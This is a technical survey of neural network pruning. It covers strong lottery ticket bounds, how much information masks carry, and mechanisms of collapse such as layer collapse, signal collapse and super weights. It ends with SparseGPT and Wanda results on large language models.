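In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) needed far fewer random weights because they approximated each target weight with a sum of several random weights. For example, if the target weight is 0.28 and the random weights are 0.62, −0.35, 0.17, −0.81 and 0.48, the closest single weight, 0.17, is off by 0.11. The sum 0.62 − 0.81 + 0.48 = 0.29 is off by only 0.01.

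Five numbers have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. The range of the subset sums grows much more slowly, so the gaps between the sums shrink by almost half with each number. The quantity of random numbers needed for a subset sum to come within ε of a target weight is therefore proportional to log(1/ε), whereas picking the best single number takes about 1/ε. Going from a precision of 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the quantity needed for subset sums but multiplies it by 100 for single numbers. George Lueker proved in 1998 that one list of this logarithmic length works, with high probability, for all targets between −0.5 and 0.5 at once.

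In a network, each random number is the product of the two weights on a path from an input, through a ReLU unit in an extra middle layer, to an output. The mask keeps the paths whose products add up to the target weight. Because ReLU units block negative values, the construction uses one set of paths for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The extra layers make the random network twice as deep as the target. The network stays narrow because all outputs can share the same middle units, each through its own weights. Pensia and colleagues proved that a width of about d log(dl/ε) is enough.

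Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently reached a logarithmic bound. They build each weight as a sum of binary fractions, so that 0.625 is a half plus an eighth. Most of these fractions are small, so they draw the random weights from a distribution with many values near zero. They also drop the assumption that layers never lengthen their inputs, which means errors can multiply from layer to layer and the precision needed for each weight may grow exponentially with depth. The number of random weights needed for each target weight depends on the logarithm of that precision, so it grows only linearly with depth.

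Nobody can do much better than a logarithm, as a counting argument shows. A random network with N weights has 2^N sub-networks. Pensia and colleagues considered all d × d layers that never lengthen their inputs, and showed that imitating each of them to within ε with a probability of at least one half takes at least ½(1/2ε)^(d²) different sub-networks. It follows that

N ≥ d² log₂(1/2ε) − 1.

For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is about 56,000 random weights for a target with 10,000 weights. It holds for any distribution of the random weights, but it matches the logarithmic upper bound only for networks of fixed depth.

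Pensia and colleagues also tried the construction on a target network with 397,000 weights that classified handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. They drew about 21 random numbers for each weight and used an optimization program to find the best subset. The resulting network matched the target's accuracy using 3.7 million random numbers, about nine for each target weight. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

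### Sparse tickets need larger random networks

The imitation in that experiment was nine times as large as the network it imitated. In *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024) point out that this is typical. Under the logarithmic bounds, the sub-network keeps a constant share of the random network's weights, so it is hardly sparse. Malach and colleagues' sub-networks are about as small as the target, but the random network around them is far larger. Natale and colleagues worked out how the size of the random network and the size of the sub-network are related.

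Suppose that the sub-network must use exactly k of the n random numbers available for each target weight. Sums of k numbers between −1 and 1 mostly lie between −√k and √k. At a precision of 0.01, each sum covers a stretch of length 0.02, so covering the range takes at least 100√k subsets. The smallest n that offers that many is:

| Numbers used (k) | Smallest list (n) | Share used |
|---|---|---|
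| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 18 | 11% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% |
| 4 | 10 | 40% |

Real lists have to be longer, because random sums overlap and leave gaps. Natale and colleagues proved that the list is long enough, with a fixed probability for any one target, when

n ≥ c · log₂(k/ε) / H₂(k/n),

where c is a constant and H₂(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy. They also proved a lower bound that nearly matches. The sparser the sub-network, the smaller the entropy and the larger the random network it has to come from.

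Removing whole neurons leaves fewer sub-networks to choose from than removing individual weights. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs has 2^1,000,000 possible masks over its weights but only 2^1,000 over its neurons. Malach and colleagues showed that removing neurons from a random two-layer network achieves no more than keeping the first layer random and training only the second. Networks trained that way cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit.

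### Attention layers and low precision

These proofs covered simple layered networks, and later work extended them to convolutional ones. Attention is harder because it multiplies two transformed copies of the input, the queries and the keys. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) noticed that the query and key matrices are adjacent in this product, so the target's two matrices can be treated as one. Pruning two random matrices can imitate that combined matrix by subset sums, without extra layers. For an input with d dimensions and H heads, a hidden dimension of about d log(Hd^(3/2)) is enough, regardless of the text's length.

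In a small test, the error fell as 0.8e^(−0.06n), where n is the hidden dimension of the random attention layer, so about every 12 extra dimensions halved it. The proof for complete transformers leaves out the normalization layers used in real ones, but Otsuka and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 architecture with random weights, using edge-popup to find the masks. Starting with query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, as the theory suggests, brought the loss closer to that of trained models.

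Other work replaces arbitrary real-valued weights with weights on a coarse grid, which chips use to save memory. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) covers both cases with one theorem. On a grid with spacing δ, a random network about log(1/δ) times as wide as the target can reproduce the target's weights exactly. The chance of failure falls exponentially as the list of random numbers grows.

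### Counting the masks

A network with N weights has about 2^(N·H₂(γ)) masks that keep the share γ. The entropy H₂(γ) is therefore the number of bits per original weight that it takes to specify one of them. With 20 weights, there are 184,756 ways to keep ten but only 190 ways to keep two. For large networks, the figures are:

| Weights kept | Bits per original weight | Bits per kept weight | Digits in the number of masks for BERT |
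|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 33 million |
| 30% | 0.88 | 2.9 | 29 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 | 16 million |
| 5% | 0.29 | 5.7 | 9.5 million |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8.1 | 2.7 million |

If the weights are random and frozen, the mask holds everything the network has learned, so the network can store no more information than the number of bits needed to specify the mask. At 1% density this limit is a twelfth of what it is at 50%. When the kept weights are trained too, their values also store information. At 10% density, each kept weight takes 16 bits in a common format, and recording its position takes about 5 more. For a language model with 7 billion weights pruned to that density, the mask would take up about 0.4 gigabytes and the kept weights 1.4.

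The point where performance drops depends on how many of the possible masks are good, so the total number of masks does not predict it. Even at 1% density, BERT has more possible masks than anyone could ever try, but random masks already do badly in BERT at moderate sparsity.

### Finding a good mask

The existence proofs do not provide a practical way to find the sub-network, because they start from a known target, which in practice would have to be trained first. Malach and colleagues showed that finding the best sub-network is computationally hard in general. A fast method that always found the best sub-network of a random three-layer network would also find the best two-layer network for any data, and researchers have strong reasons to think no fast method can do that. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary data may be much easier. Fischer and Burkholz, whose work Natale and colleagues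 summarize, hid good sparse sub-networks inside large random networks and tested whether search methods could recover them. They concluded that such sub-networks typically exist for common tasks and that the search methods are the weak point.

A weakness of edge-popup is that someone has to choose in advance each layer's density, the share of its weights to keep. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, calculate that a three-layer network with only 950 weights has more than 18 million combinations of layer densities. Their method avoids this choice by giving each layer a second set of scores that belong to no weights, then keeping the weights whose scores are in the top half of the two sets combined. If a layer has 100 weights and 20 of the 100 top scores belong to them, its density is 20%.

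They tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with a network that has three hidden layers of 256 units. For the other methods, they took the masks and applied them to the random starting weights. Without any training of those weights, the accuracies at 90% sparsity were:

| How the mask was chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 8.9 |
| SNIP | 9.5 |
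| GraSP | 11.3 |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | 64.2 |
| Edge-popup | 77.7 |
| Double-scoring | 78.0 |

At this sparsity, double-scoring is no more accurate than edge-popup, so its main benefit is avoiding the search over layer densities. Double-scoring reached its higher accuracy of 82.7% in a network with only 81% of its weights removed. Edge-popup's accuracy fell to 60.6% at 95% sparsity, as one might expect, since a sparser mask can store less information.

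SNIP and GraSP choose masks for networks that will be trained afterwards, so guessing-level accuracy is expected here. The 64% for iterative magnitude pruning is more surprising because its weights had been reset to their random starting values. That accuracy comes from the mask alone, so the mask must contain a good deal of information about the images.

A sub-network that works without training may not train well, and the existence theorems do not cover whether it will. Christopherson and colleagues found that their sub-networks did about as well after training as those from other lottery ticket methods.

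### Masks chosen without the data

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that there is a basic obstacle to finding a ticket without training the large network. A mask that someone chooses with the help of the data works like a set of extra parameters, and a mask chosen without the data does not. They define the effective parameter count of a sub-network, up to logarithmic factors, as

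p_eff = (number of kept weights) + I(mask; data),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the mask reveals about the training data. It is zero for a random mask and can never exceed the logarithm of the number of masks.

A network with a million weights and a density of 5% has 50,000 effective parameters if its mask is random. A mask that depends on the data can hold up to 286,000 bits, which would bring the total to about 336,000, nearly seven times as many. As the density falls, this ratio grows but the total shrinks, so even the best mask cannot make up for removing almost all the weights.

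The count matters because of the law of robustness, a result by Bubeck and Sellke. If the labels of n training examples contain some noise, a network that fits them more closely than the noise should allow has memorized part of the noise. Fitting them this closely and smoothly, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, takes about nD parameters, where D is the number of dimensions of each input. If the network has only p parameters, fewer than nD, its steepest slope must be at least of the order of √(nD/p). Kumar and colleagues proved the same for pruned networks, with p_eff in place of p. In the example, the random mask raises this minimum slope by a factor of up to 2.6.

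The theorem still holds even if we test every possible mask on the data and keep the best, because a mask chosen this way depends on the data and so has a high effective parameter count. Such a search would also take far longer than training the full network.

Kumar and colleagues tested this idea by training pruned networks to memorize noisy data, including random labels. At the same sparsity, networks pruned during or after training memorized more than those pruned at initialization. They also tracked how strongly a network's output matched the noise in its labels. The match grew during each round of training and shrank each time weights were pruned, which suggests that each round of iterative pruning removes weights but adds information to the mask.

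These experiments measure proxies for mutual information, because it can be computed exactly only for tiny networks. Kumar and colleagues assume, without proof, that iterative magnitude pruning produces masks with high mutual information. Their theorem shows that a network with too few effective parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly, but having enough of them doesn't guarantee good performance. For example, a mask that stored a copy of some training examples would have high mutual information but be useless.

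The result leaves room for faster methods, because the mask must depend on the data but the full network need not be trained to the end. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a search that learns a mask near the start of training by making the sparse network's outputs resemble those of the dense one. On ResNet-20 with 99.3% of the weights removed, it reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, compared with 68.3% in 95.2 minutes for iterative pruning with rewinding. Neither sub-network matches the full network at that size, and the advantage over rewinding is clear only at very high sparsity. Interest in the search has cooled, though, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* quotes Frankle as no longer thinking that people should work on lottery tickets as a research area.

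### What this means for pretrained language models

The existence theorems concern how large a random network must be to contain a given smaller one, whereas pruning a language model shrinks a large network that is already trained. The weights that pruning keeps hold knowledge from pretraining, so the limit on what a mask can store does not limit the pruned model. The theorems also cover every target of a given shape and every input up to a given length, but a pruned language model only has to imitate one network on text that people write. The theorems therefore neither guarantee nor rule out that a language model has a matching sub-network with 1% of its weights.

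The theorem in *No Free Prune* does not directly apply to large language models either. Its main condition is that a model's training error is below the noise level, but Kumar and colleagues note that large language models see each piece of training text only once and do not fit it that closely. They suspect that a similar result holds for language models but would need a different proof.

It is also harder to say which masks are independent of the data in a pretrained model. Magnitude pruning of BERT uses no text, yet its mask depends on the pretraining text, because pretraining determined which weights are small. This may partly explain why such a simple rule beats random pruning by so much.

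Random masks can work if they only determine which weights to train. Adewuyi and colleagues cite work by Xu and Zhang in which fine-tuning a random 0.001% of a language model's weights was enough for some tasks. In Adewuyi and colleagues' own experiments, training a random 1% of the weights across the whole model worked better than training weights in only the first or last layer. The frozen weights kept their learned values, so the mask did not need to depend on the data.

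## What fails in the network past the threshold

Past the threshold, each further cut lowers performance more, but a pruning curve doesn't show what has failed in the network. In the simplest case, pruning removes every weight in one layer. If the network passes its input through one layer after another, no signal gets past that layer, and the network gives the same output for every input. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, call this layer collapse when it happens while other layers still have weights that could be pruned instead.

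### An emptied layer

Tanaka and colleagues measure pruning by the compression ratio, the original number of weights divided by the number left. A network needs at least one weight in each layer, so the ratio for N weights in L layers can be at most N/L. Pruning could reduce VGG-19, which has 20 million weights in 19 layers, to 19 weights without emptying a layer, though the network would be useless long before then. The critical compression is the highest ratio a particular pruning method reaches without emptying a layer, and for many methods it is far below N/L.

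A network with one input, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has three layers of 100, 10,000 and 100 weights. Keeping one weight per layer would give the highest possible compression ratio, 10,200/3 = 3,400. Many methods that prune before training, such as SNIP, score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, or use a closely related score. Tanaka and colleagues proved that in networks of ReLU-like units without bias terms, the product of weight and gradient adds up to the same total in every layer. If that total is 100, the average score is 1 in the two small layers and 0.01 in the large one. If all the weights within a layer also score the same, removing the 10,000 lowest-scoring weights at once empties the middle layer. The network then fails at 98% sparsity, a compression ratio of 51, because the remaining 200 weights cannot pass a signal through the empty layer.

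Pruning in steps avoids this. Suppose the first step removes 9,000 weights from the middle layer and the method then recomputes the scores. The layer's total score again equals that of each other layer, but it is now divided among only 1,000 weights, so their average score is a tenth of the small layers' average instead of a hundredth. Once the middle layer is down to 100 weights, all three layers have the same average score, and from then on they shrink together.

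Other methods empty different layers. Magnitude pruning of an untrained network empties the widest layers first, because standard initialization gives wider layers smaller weights. Random pruning removes the same share of weights from every layer, so the smallest layers run out first. At 99% sparsity, random pruning leaves each of the toy network's two small layers with about one weight on average, and there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them is empty.

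Layer collapse, in which pruning removes every weight in a layer, may also help explain why iterative magnitude pruning works better than one large cut. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the sum of squared weights changes at the same rate in every layer of a simple network. Tanaka and colleagues hypothesize that training therefore pushes the layers towards similar totals, so a heavily pruned layer's surviving weights grow relative to those in other layers after each round. Iterative magnitude pruning also suffered layer collapse when it used too few rounds.

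To test their account, they built a method called SynFlow, which scores each weight by the strength of all the paths through it and recomputes the scores 100 times. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, the other methods suddenly lost accuracy when they removed all the weights in a layer. Only SynFlow reached the theoretical limit of compression without collapse. Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, it did better than the others above a compression ratio of about 32, which means removing about 97% of the weights. Below that, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better.

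Complete layer collapse is less of a danger in language models because the signal can pass around an empty layer, but a milder version can occur. Jang and colleagues nearly emptied some of OPT-125M's attention matrices when they pruned the model by ranking all its weights together by size.

### Signals that drift or fade

A layer can also stay connected but pass on a distorted signal. Many image networks use batch normalization, which stores the mean and variance of each channel's activations during training and later uses them to centre and rescale the activations. Pruning changes the activations, but the stored values stay the same until someone updates them.

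*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) traces a collapse to this mismatch in small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. Pruning every layer at the same rate left the first layer with too few weights. In the convolutional networks where this happened, re-estimating the stored statistics from one pass over unlabelled training data recovered 83% to 92% of the lost performance. In one of these networks, the number of badly damaged classes fell from 17 to one. Updating only the means produced the whole gain, while updating only the variances produced 0.5% of it. Updating only the first normalization layer produced 98% of the gain.

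Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, instead attribute the failure to a loss of variance in the activations. Removing weights reduces the variance of a layer's activations, but batch normalization still scales them using the larger variance from before pruning. The next layer therefore receives a weaker signal, and the loss compounds with depth. If each layer keeps 90% of the variance, about 7% remains after 25 layers (0.9²⁵). In the last layers, the activations hardly differ between inputs, so the network can no longer distinguish them.

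Saikumar and Varghese's repair, REFLOW, restores the signal without changing any trainable weight. At 80% sparsity, it raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNeXt-101 from 4.1% to 78.9% and that of ResNet-152 from under 1% to 68.2%. The weights that one-shot magnitude pruning kept were therefore already nearly sufficient for the task. Saikumar and Varghese also found that on MobileNet, a small image network, more elaborate ways of choosing the weights improved on magnitude pruning by at most 2 points unless they also adjusted the kept weights. Random pruning did far worse, so the choice of weights still matters, but magnitude is already a good criterion.

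The disagreement over means and variances may come from differences between the networks. A loss of variance that compounds from layer to layer should do more harm in a network with 101 layers than in a small attack detector whose damage is in its first layer. Neither repair applies directly to Transformers, which normally use layer normalization. Layer normalization computes its statistics afresh for each input, so it has no stored values to go out of date.

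### Damage in a few layers

*Breaking the Compression Barrier* studies networks that have already been retrained. Its method, BRIDGE, prunes a network well beyond the point of collapse and then restores a few weights. In the main runs, the researchers removed 30% of the remaining weights per round (10% for the vision transformer) and fine-tuned the network after each round. Accuracy dropped sharply at about 98% sparsity in VGG-16 when they removed individual weights, at about 90% when they removed whole channels, and at about 60% in a vision transformer under structured pruning.

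In VGG-16 at 94.2% sparsity, before performance dropped, few activations had a different sign from the full network's. At 99.5%, after the drop, many did, mostly in a small number of layers. About 56% of the signs had flipped in layers 13 and 14, compared with only 28% in layer 15. Random signs would disagree half of the time, so layers 13 and 14 had kept essentially nothing of the original pattern. In the vision transformer, pruning from 64% to 71% sparsity noticeably changed the share of surviving channels in only two types of component.

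The flips show where a collapsed network differs from the full one, but they could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The same pattern would appear if most of the network were slightly damaged and a few layers amplified the error.

BRIDGE locates the onset of collapse with a simple rule. If A(sᵢ) is the accuracy at the i-th sparsity tested, the onset is the lowest sparsity at which

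A(sᵢ₊₁) − 2A(sᵢ) + A(sᵢ₋₁) < −0.5,

with accuracy in percent. This second difference is near zero while accuracy declines in a straight line and becomes strongly negative where the decline speeds up. A smooth curve can satisfy the rule too. The worked curve from the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues has accuracies of 92.0, 91.8, 91.4 and 89.8 at sparsities of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The second difference is −0.2 at 80% and −1.2 at 90%, so the rule would report a collapse starting at 90% on a curve that has no break anywhere. The result also depends on how far apart the tested sparsities are.

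BRIDGE restores weights in the layers whose activations least resemble the full network's. It ranks the removed weights in those layers by a gradient-based score and brings back the top-ranked ones, with their values initially set to zero. A controller trained by reinforcement learning sets how many weights each layer regains, and the network is then fine-tuned further. The restored network is compared with an ordinarily pruned network of the same sparsity, so any gain comes from better weights and the extra training, not from having more weights.

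BRIDGE produced modest gains in accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, fell from 87.3% accuracy at 98.7% sparsity to 83.7% at 99.3%, where BRIDGE raised it to 85.2%. This 1.49-point gain was the largest under unstructured pruning. Under structured pruning, the largest gain in the main experiments was 4.77 points, on ResNet-20 at 81% sparsity.

In a control experiment on EfficientNet-B0 at 99.3% sparsity, restoring randomly chosen weights in fixed proportions gave 82.9% accuracy, worse than restoring none. Choosing the weights by the gradient-based score gave 84.8%. The full method, which adds a learned controller, averaged 85.1%, within the noise of the simpler one. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right weights, and little from the controller. The full method recovered less than half of the 3.6 points lost between 98.7% and 99.3% sparsity, so poorly chosen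 weights account for only part of the decline.

### The layers that lead up to an answer

Removing whole layers from a language model can destroy its performance even when the remaining layers are intact. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* examines this in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers applied each model's final output step to the activations of every intermediate layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. For each layer they computed the decision margin, which is the correct option's score minus the highest score among the wrong options, averaged over many multiple-choice questions. If the correct option scores 2.1 on one question and the others score 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, the margin for that question is −0.9.

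The margin stayed negative through the early layers and turned positive at a transition layer, rather than growing steadily with depth. The transition came at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The study calls the layers before this point the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase. Early in the silent phase, the readout favours one option, such as B, whatever the question. Its choices then spread across the options before it comes to favour the correct one.

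The researchers pruned the models one layer at a time, always removing the layer that changed its input least and measuring the changes again after each removal. In the two Llama models, the first layers removed came from the decisive phase, and the margin still turned positive. When pruning reached earlier layers, at 37.5% of layers removed, accuracy had collapsed and the margin stayed negative to the end. Across combinations of model and task, the position of the transition layer correlated at −0.96 with the critical pruning threshold, so models with earlier transition layers tolerate more pruning.

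That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from three models, two of which have almost the same transition layer, so it probably mostly reflects the difference between Llama and Qwen. The pruning procedure also creates some of the correlation. If it removes late layers first, a model with a longer decisive phase can lose more layers before pruning reaches the earlier ones. Qwen3-4B also fits the pattern less well than the Llama models, because it had not yet collapsed after its fourth removal, which was layer 2, deep in the silent phase.

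Removing particular layers from Llama-3-8B is a more direct test. These are the accuracies, in percent, on the seven tests:

| Test | Answer options | Without layer 17 | Without layer 19 | Without 17 and 18 | Without 18 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 72.3 | 82.7 | 55.0 | 65.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 68.0 | 80.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 47.4 | 71.9 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | 4 | 57.0 | 64.7 | 41.4 | 54.5 |
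| PIQA | 2 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 77.8 |

Layer 17, just before the transition, matters much more than layer 19, just after it, on the four tests with four options, but there is almost no difference on the three tests with two options. Layer 17 may therefore be more important for choosing among four options than for making decisions in general. Removing layer 16, also in the silent phase, did little harm (an average of 74.8%, against 75.9% without layer 19), so not every early layer is critical on its own.

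The researchers also added random noise to the activations. Small amounts sharply lowered the margin in the silent phase, while the decisive phase withstood much larger amounts. But noise added early passes through more layers, so it has more chances to grow. Fine-tuning a pruned model for three passes over the data partly restored the transition when 37.5% of layers had been removed, but not at 40.6% or 43.8%, which suggests that too few layers were left for the model to reach an answer.

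These findings all concern multiple-choice questions, and the study leaves open whether free-form text has a comparable transition. Multiple-choice scores also make badly damaged models hard to compare. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports that at 90% and 99% sparsity, the pruning method with the best multiple-choice average on Qwen3-14B had infinite perplexity. Its score came from lucky guessing.

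### A few weights that the model depends on

The most extreme failures come from removing almost nothing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than the one they had kept:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
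|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1 | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2 | 6.1 |
| Without the super weight, its activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

Which weights are removed can therefore matter far more than how many. Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have one to three such super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six.

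Super weights sit in the matrix that writes a feed-forward block's output back into the stream between layers, usually in one of the first few layers. Multiplying a large input by this large weight produces an enormous activation, which passes through the remaining layers almost unchanged because each layer adds its output to its input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) had already described such activations, which can be 100,000 times larger than others and stay largely constant whatever the input. Without its super weight, Llama-7B puts far more probability on common words such as "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability, and the damaged one predicted "the" with 9%.

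The last row of the table shows a test of this mechanism. Restoring the large activation by hand, with the super weight still removed, recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The super weight therefore acts partly through this activation and must also act in some other way.

Magnitude pruning keeps super weights at any practical sparsity because they are among the largest weights in the model, so they do not explain the ordinary pruning curve. Random pruning can remove them, which may be part of the reason it harms large language models so much. In a model with three super weights, the chance that all three survive random pruning is 73% at 10% sparsity, 34% at 30% and 12.5% at 50%.

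Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Zeroing the published super weights ruined all five models they tested. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 48,000 when they zeroed two weights. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix and found no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but they chose the weights differently in the two halves of the experiment. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by the activations they produce, and their earlier comparison with 7,000 large weights had shown that size alone is a poor guide.

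Another search found fragile spots in some of those seemingly robust models. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when noise disturbed the input, then switched them off one by one until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Switching off four neurons ruined the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and switching off three ruined a model with 72 billion weights. Switching off a neuron removes its whole output, so it cuts more than removing one weight does. Qin and colleagues describe the failure as a sharp phase transition. However, their search stops at the first large jump in perplexity, so it would find a jump at the end of the sequence in any model that has one.

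The weights whose removal breaks a model need not be large. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) ranks weights by −w·g, where w is the weight and g its gradient. This first-order term of the Taylor expansion, which Le Cun and colleagues dropped, estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. Removing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, one in two million, brought LLaMA3.2-3B to nearly zero on most of the coding, mathematics and commonsense tests. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did far less damage. Over-pruned models can also repeat themselves. Qwen3-4B, for example, answered one arithmetic problem by repeating a name endlessly.

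According to the formula, removing the weights with the most negative scores should lower the loss, but it ruined the models too. The score therefore identifies weights the model is sensitive to, but it cannot predict the effect of removing them entirely.

### Surviving parts that mislead

Pruning can also leave the important parts of a network in place but cut off the information they need. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2, using a task that earlier researchers had traced mostly to 26 attention heads. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Some of the 26 heads, called "name movers", copy the right name to the output. The unpruned model preferred the right name to the other one in 94.8% of such sentences.

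Removing the half of all heads with the smallest weights eliminated the name movers and left accuracy at 45.7%, close to chance. Removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below chance. The name movers still copied a name, but usually the wrong one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the equivalent of "John" and 5% to "Mary". With 70% of the neurons removed, accuracy rose to 42.2% because the misleading signal had also faded.

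This failure did not show up in perplexity, which was 74.6 for the model that preferred the wrong name and 140.1 for one that had lost a random 30% of its heads, even though the second model was right twice as often (36.4%). Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of neurons that had given the heads information about who was who. The attention patterns fit this explanation, but nobody restored the neurons to see whether the heads recovered. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also say that pruning removed the largest neurons, but their procedure removes the smallest. The models were not retrained, and retraining might undo much of the damage.

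### Which explanations compete

Several of these failures can occur in the same model, because different cuts cause them. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the super weight is in layer 1, which the layer-pruning study never removed, even when it cut half of the layers. The model had already collapsed with 37.5% of its layers removed, so losing the super weight cannot have caused that collapse.

A network may fail right after one large cut because the cut removed weights it needs, or because the remaining weights could still do the job but receive a distorted signal. Results from image networks favour the distorted signal, since repairing batch normalization restored most of the accuracy without restoring any weights. Results for LLaMA-2-7B also favour this explanation, since retraining with the same mask reversed most of the damage from magnitude pruning.

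Retraining did not fully restore LLaMA-2-7B, however, and the networks in the BRIDGE study lost accuracy even after long fine-tuning, which also updates the stored statistics. The remaining loss is more likely to come from a shortage of useful weights, and the choice of weights made a measurable difference to it. A collapse measured before retraining can thus have a different cause from one measured after it, even at the same sparsity.

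Researchers have tested some of these explanations more directly than others. The evidence for super weights is the strongest because it includes a removal, a control and a partial restoration. Changing the scores removed the sudden drop caused by layer collapse, and updating the statistics repaired the attack detectors. The decision-transition account has only partial support of this kind. Removing layers near the transition harms the model, but nobody has yet moved the transition to an earlier layer and checked whether the model tolerates more pruning.

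None of these mechanisms accounts well for BERT's gentle decline between 50% and 70% sparsity. Magnitude pruning within reasonable limits keeps the largest weights and leaves no layer empty, and Gordon and colleagues trained each pruned network further. Removing larger and larger weights does increasing damage, which explains that part of the curve without any single part of the network failing. Critical exponents fitted to the final collapse, such as those of Pesce and colleagues, do not help to choose between mechanisms, because they describe only how steeply accuracy falls.

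## Where the threshold lies in large language models

Researchers can prune BERT many times and retrain it after each cut because it is small. Doing the same with a model that has billions of weights takes far more computation. Magnitude pruning without retraining can ruin a large model, as it did to LLaMA-2-7B, whose perplexity reached 44,000. Early measurements of the threshold in large models therefore relied on new pruning methods that limit the damage without training.

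### Pruning billions of weights without retraining

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, treat each layer as a separate problem. They run 128 passages of web text through the model, record the inputs X that reach a layer with weights W, and look for sparse weights Ŵ that keep

‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. The layer then gives nearly the same output as before. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon, which only approximate the loss of a whole network, are exact here.

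Adjusting the remaining weights after pruning takes a lot of computation. Each output of a layer has its own row of weights and its own mask, so it would need its own inverse Hessian. Computing all of these takes about d⁴ steps for a layer with d inputs and d outputs. SparseGPT goes through the inputs in a fixed order, and when it removes a weight, it adjusts only the weights that come later in the same row. All rows can then use the same sequence of inverses, which reduces the work to about d³ steps. SparseGPT pruned OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, in about four hours on a single GPU.

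Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, left out the repair step. Their method, Wanda, gives each weight the score

|w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ measures how large the weight's input is over the sample text. Suppose that a neuron has weights of 0.1 and 0.6, and that their inputs are typically 50 and 1. The smaller weight contributes about 5 to the output and the larger one 0.6, so removing the larger one does less harm. Such cases matter in language models with more than about 6 billion weights, where a few inputs are around 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights of each output neuron and leaves the others unchanged. Its score is what remains of SparseGPT's criterion if one ignores the interactions between inputs, so it relates to SparseGPT much as Optimal Brain Damage relates to Optimal Brain Surgeon.

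Frantar and Alistarh removed half of the weights from every model in the OPT family. These are some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Magnitude pruning | SparseGPT | Change with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 17,000 | 17.46 | +19% |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 | +6% |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 | +10% |
| OPT-30B | 9.56 | 168 | 9.79 | +2% |
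| OPT-66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 | 0% |
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | −2% |

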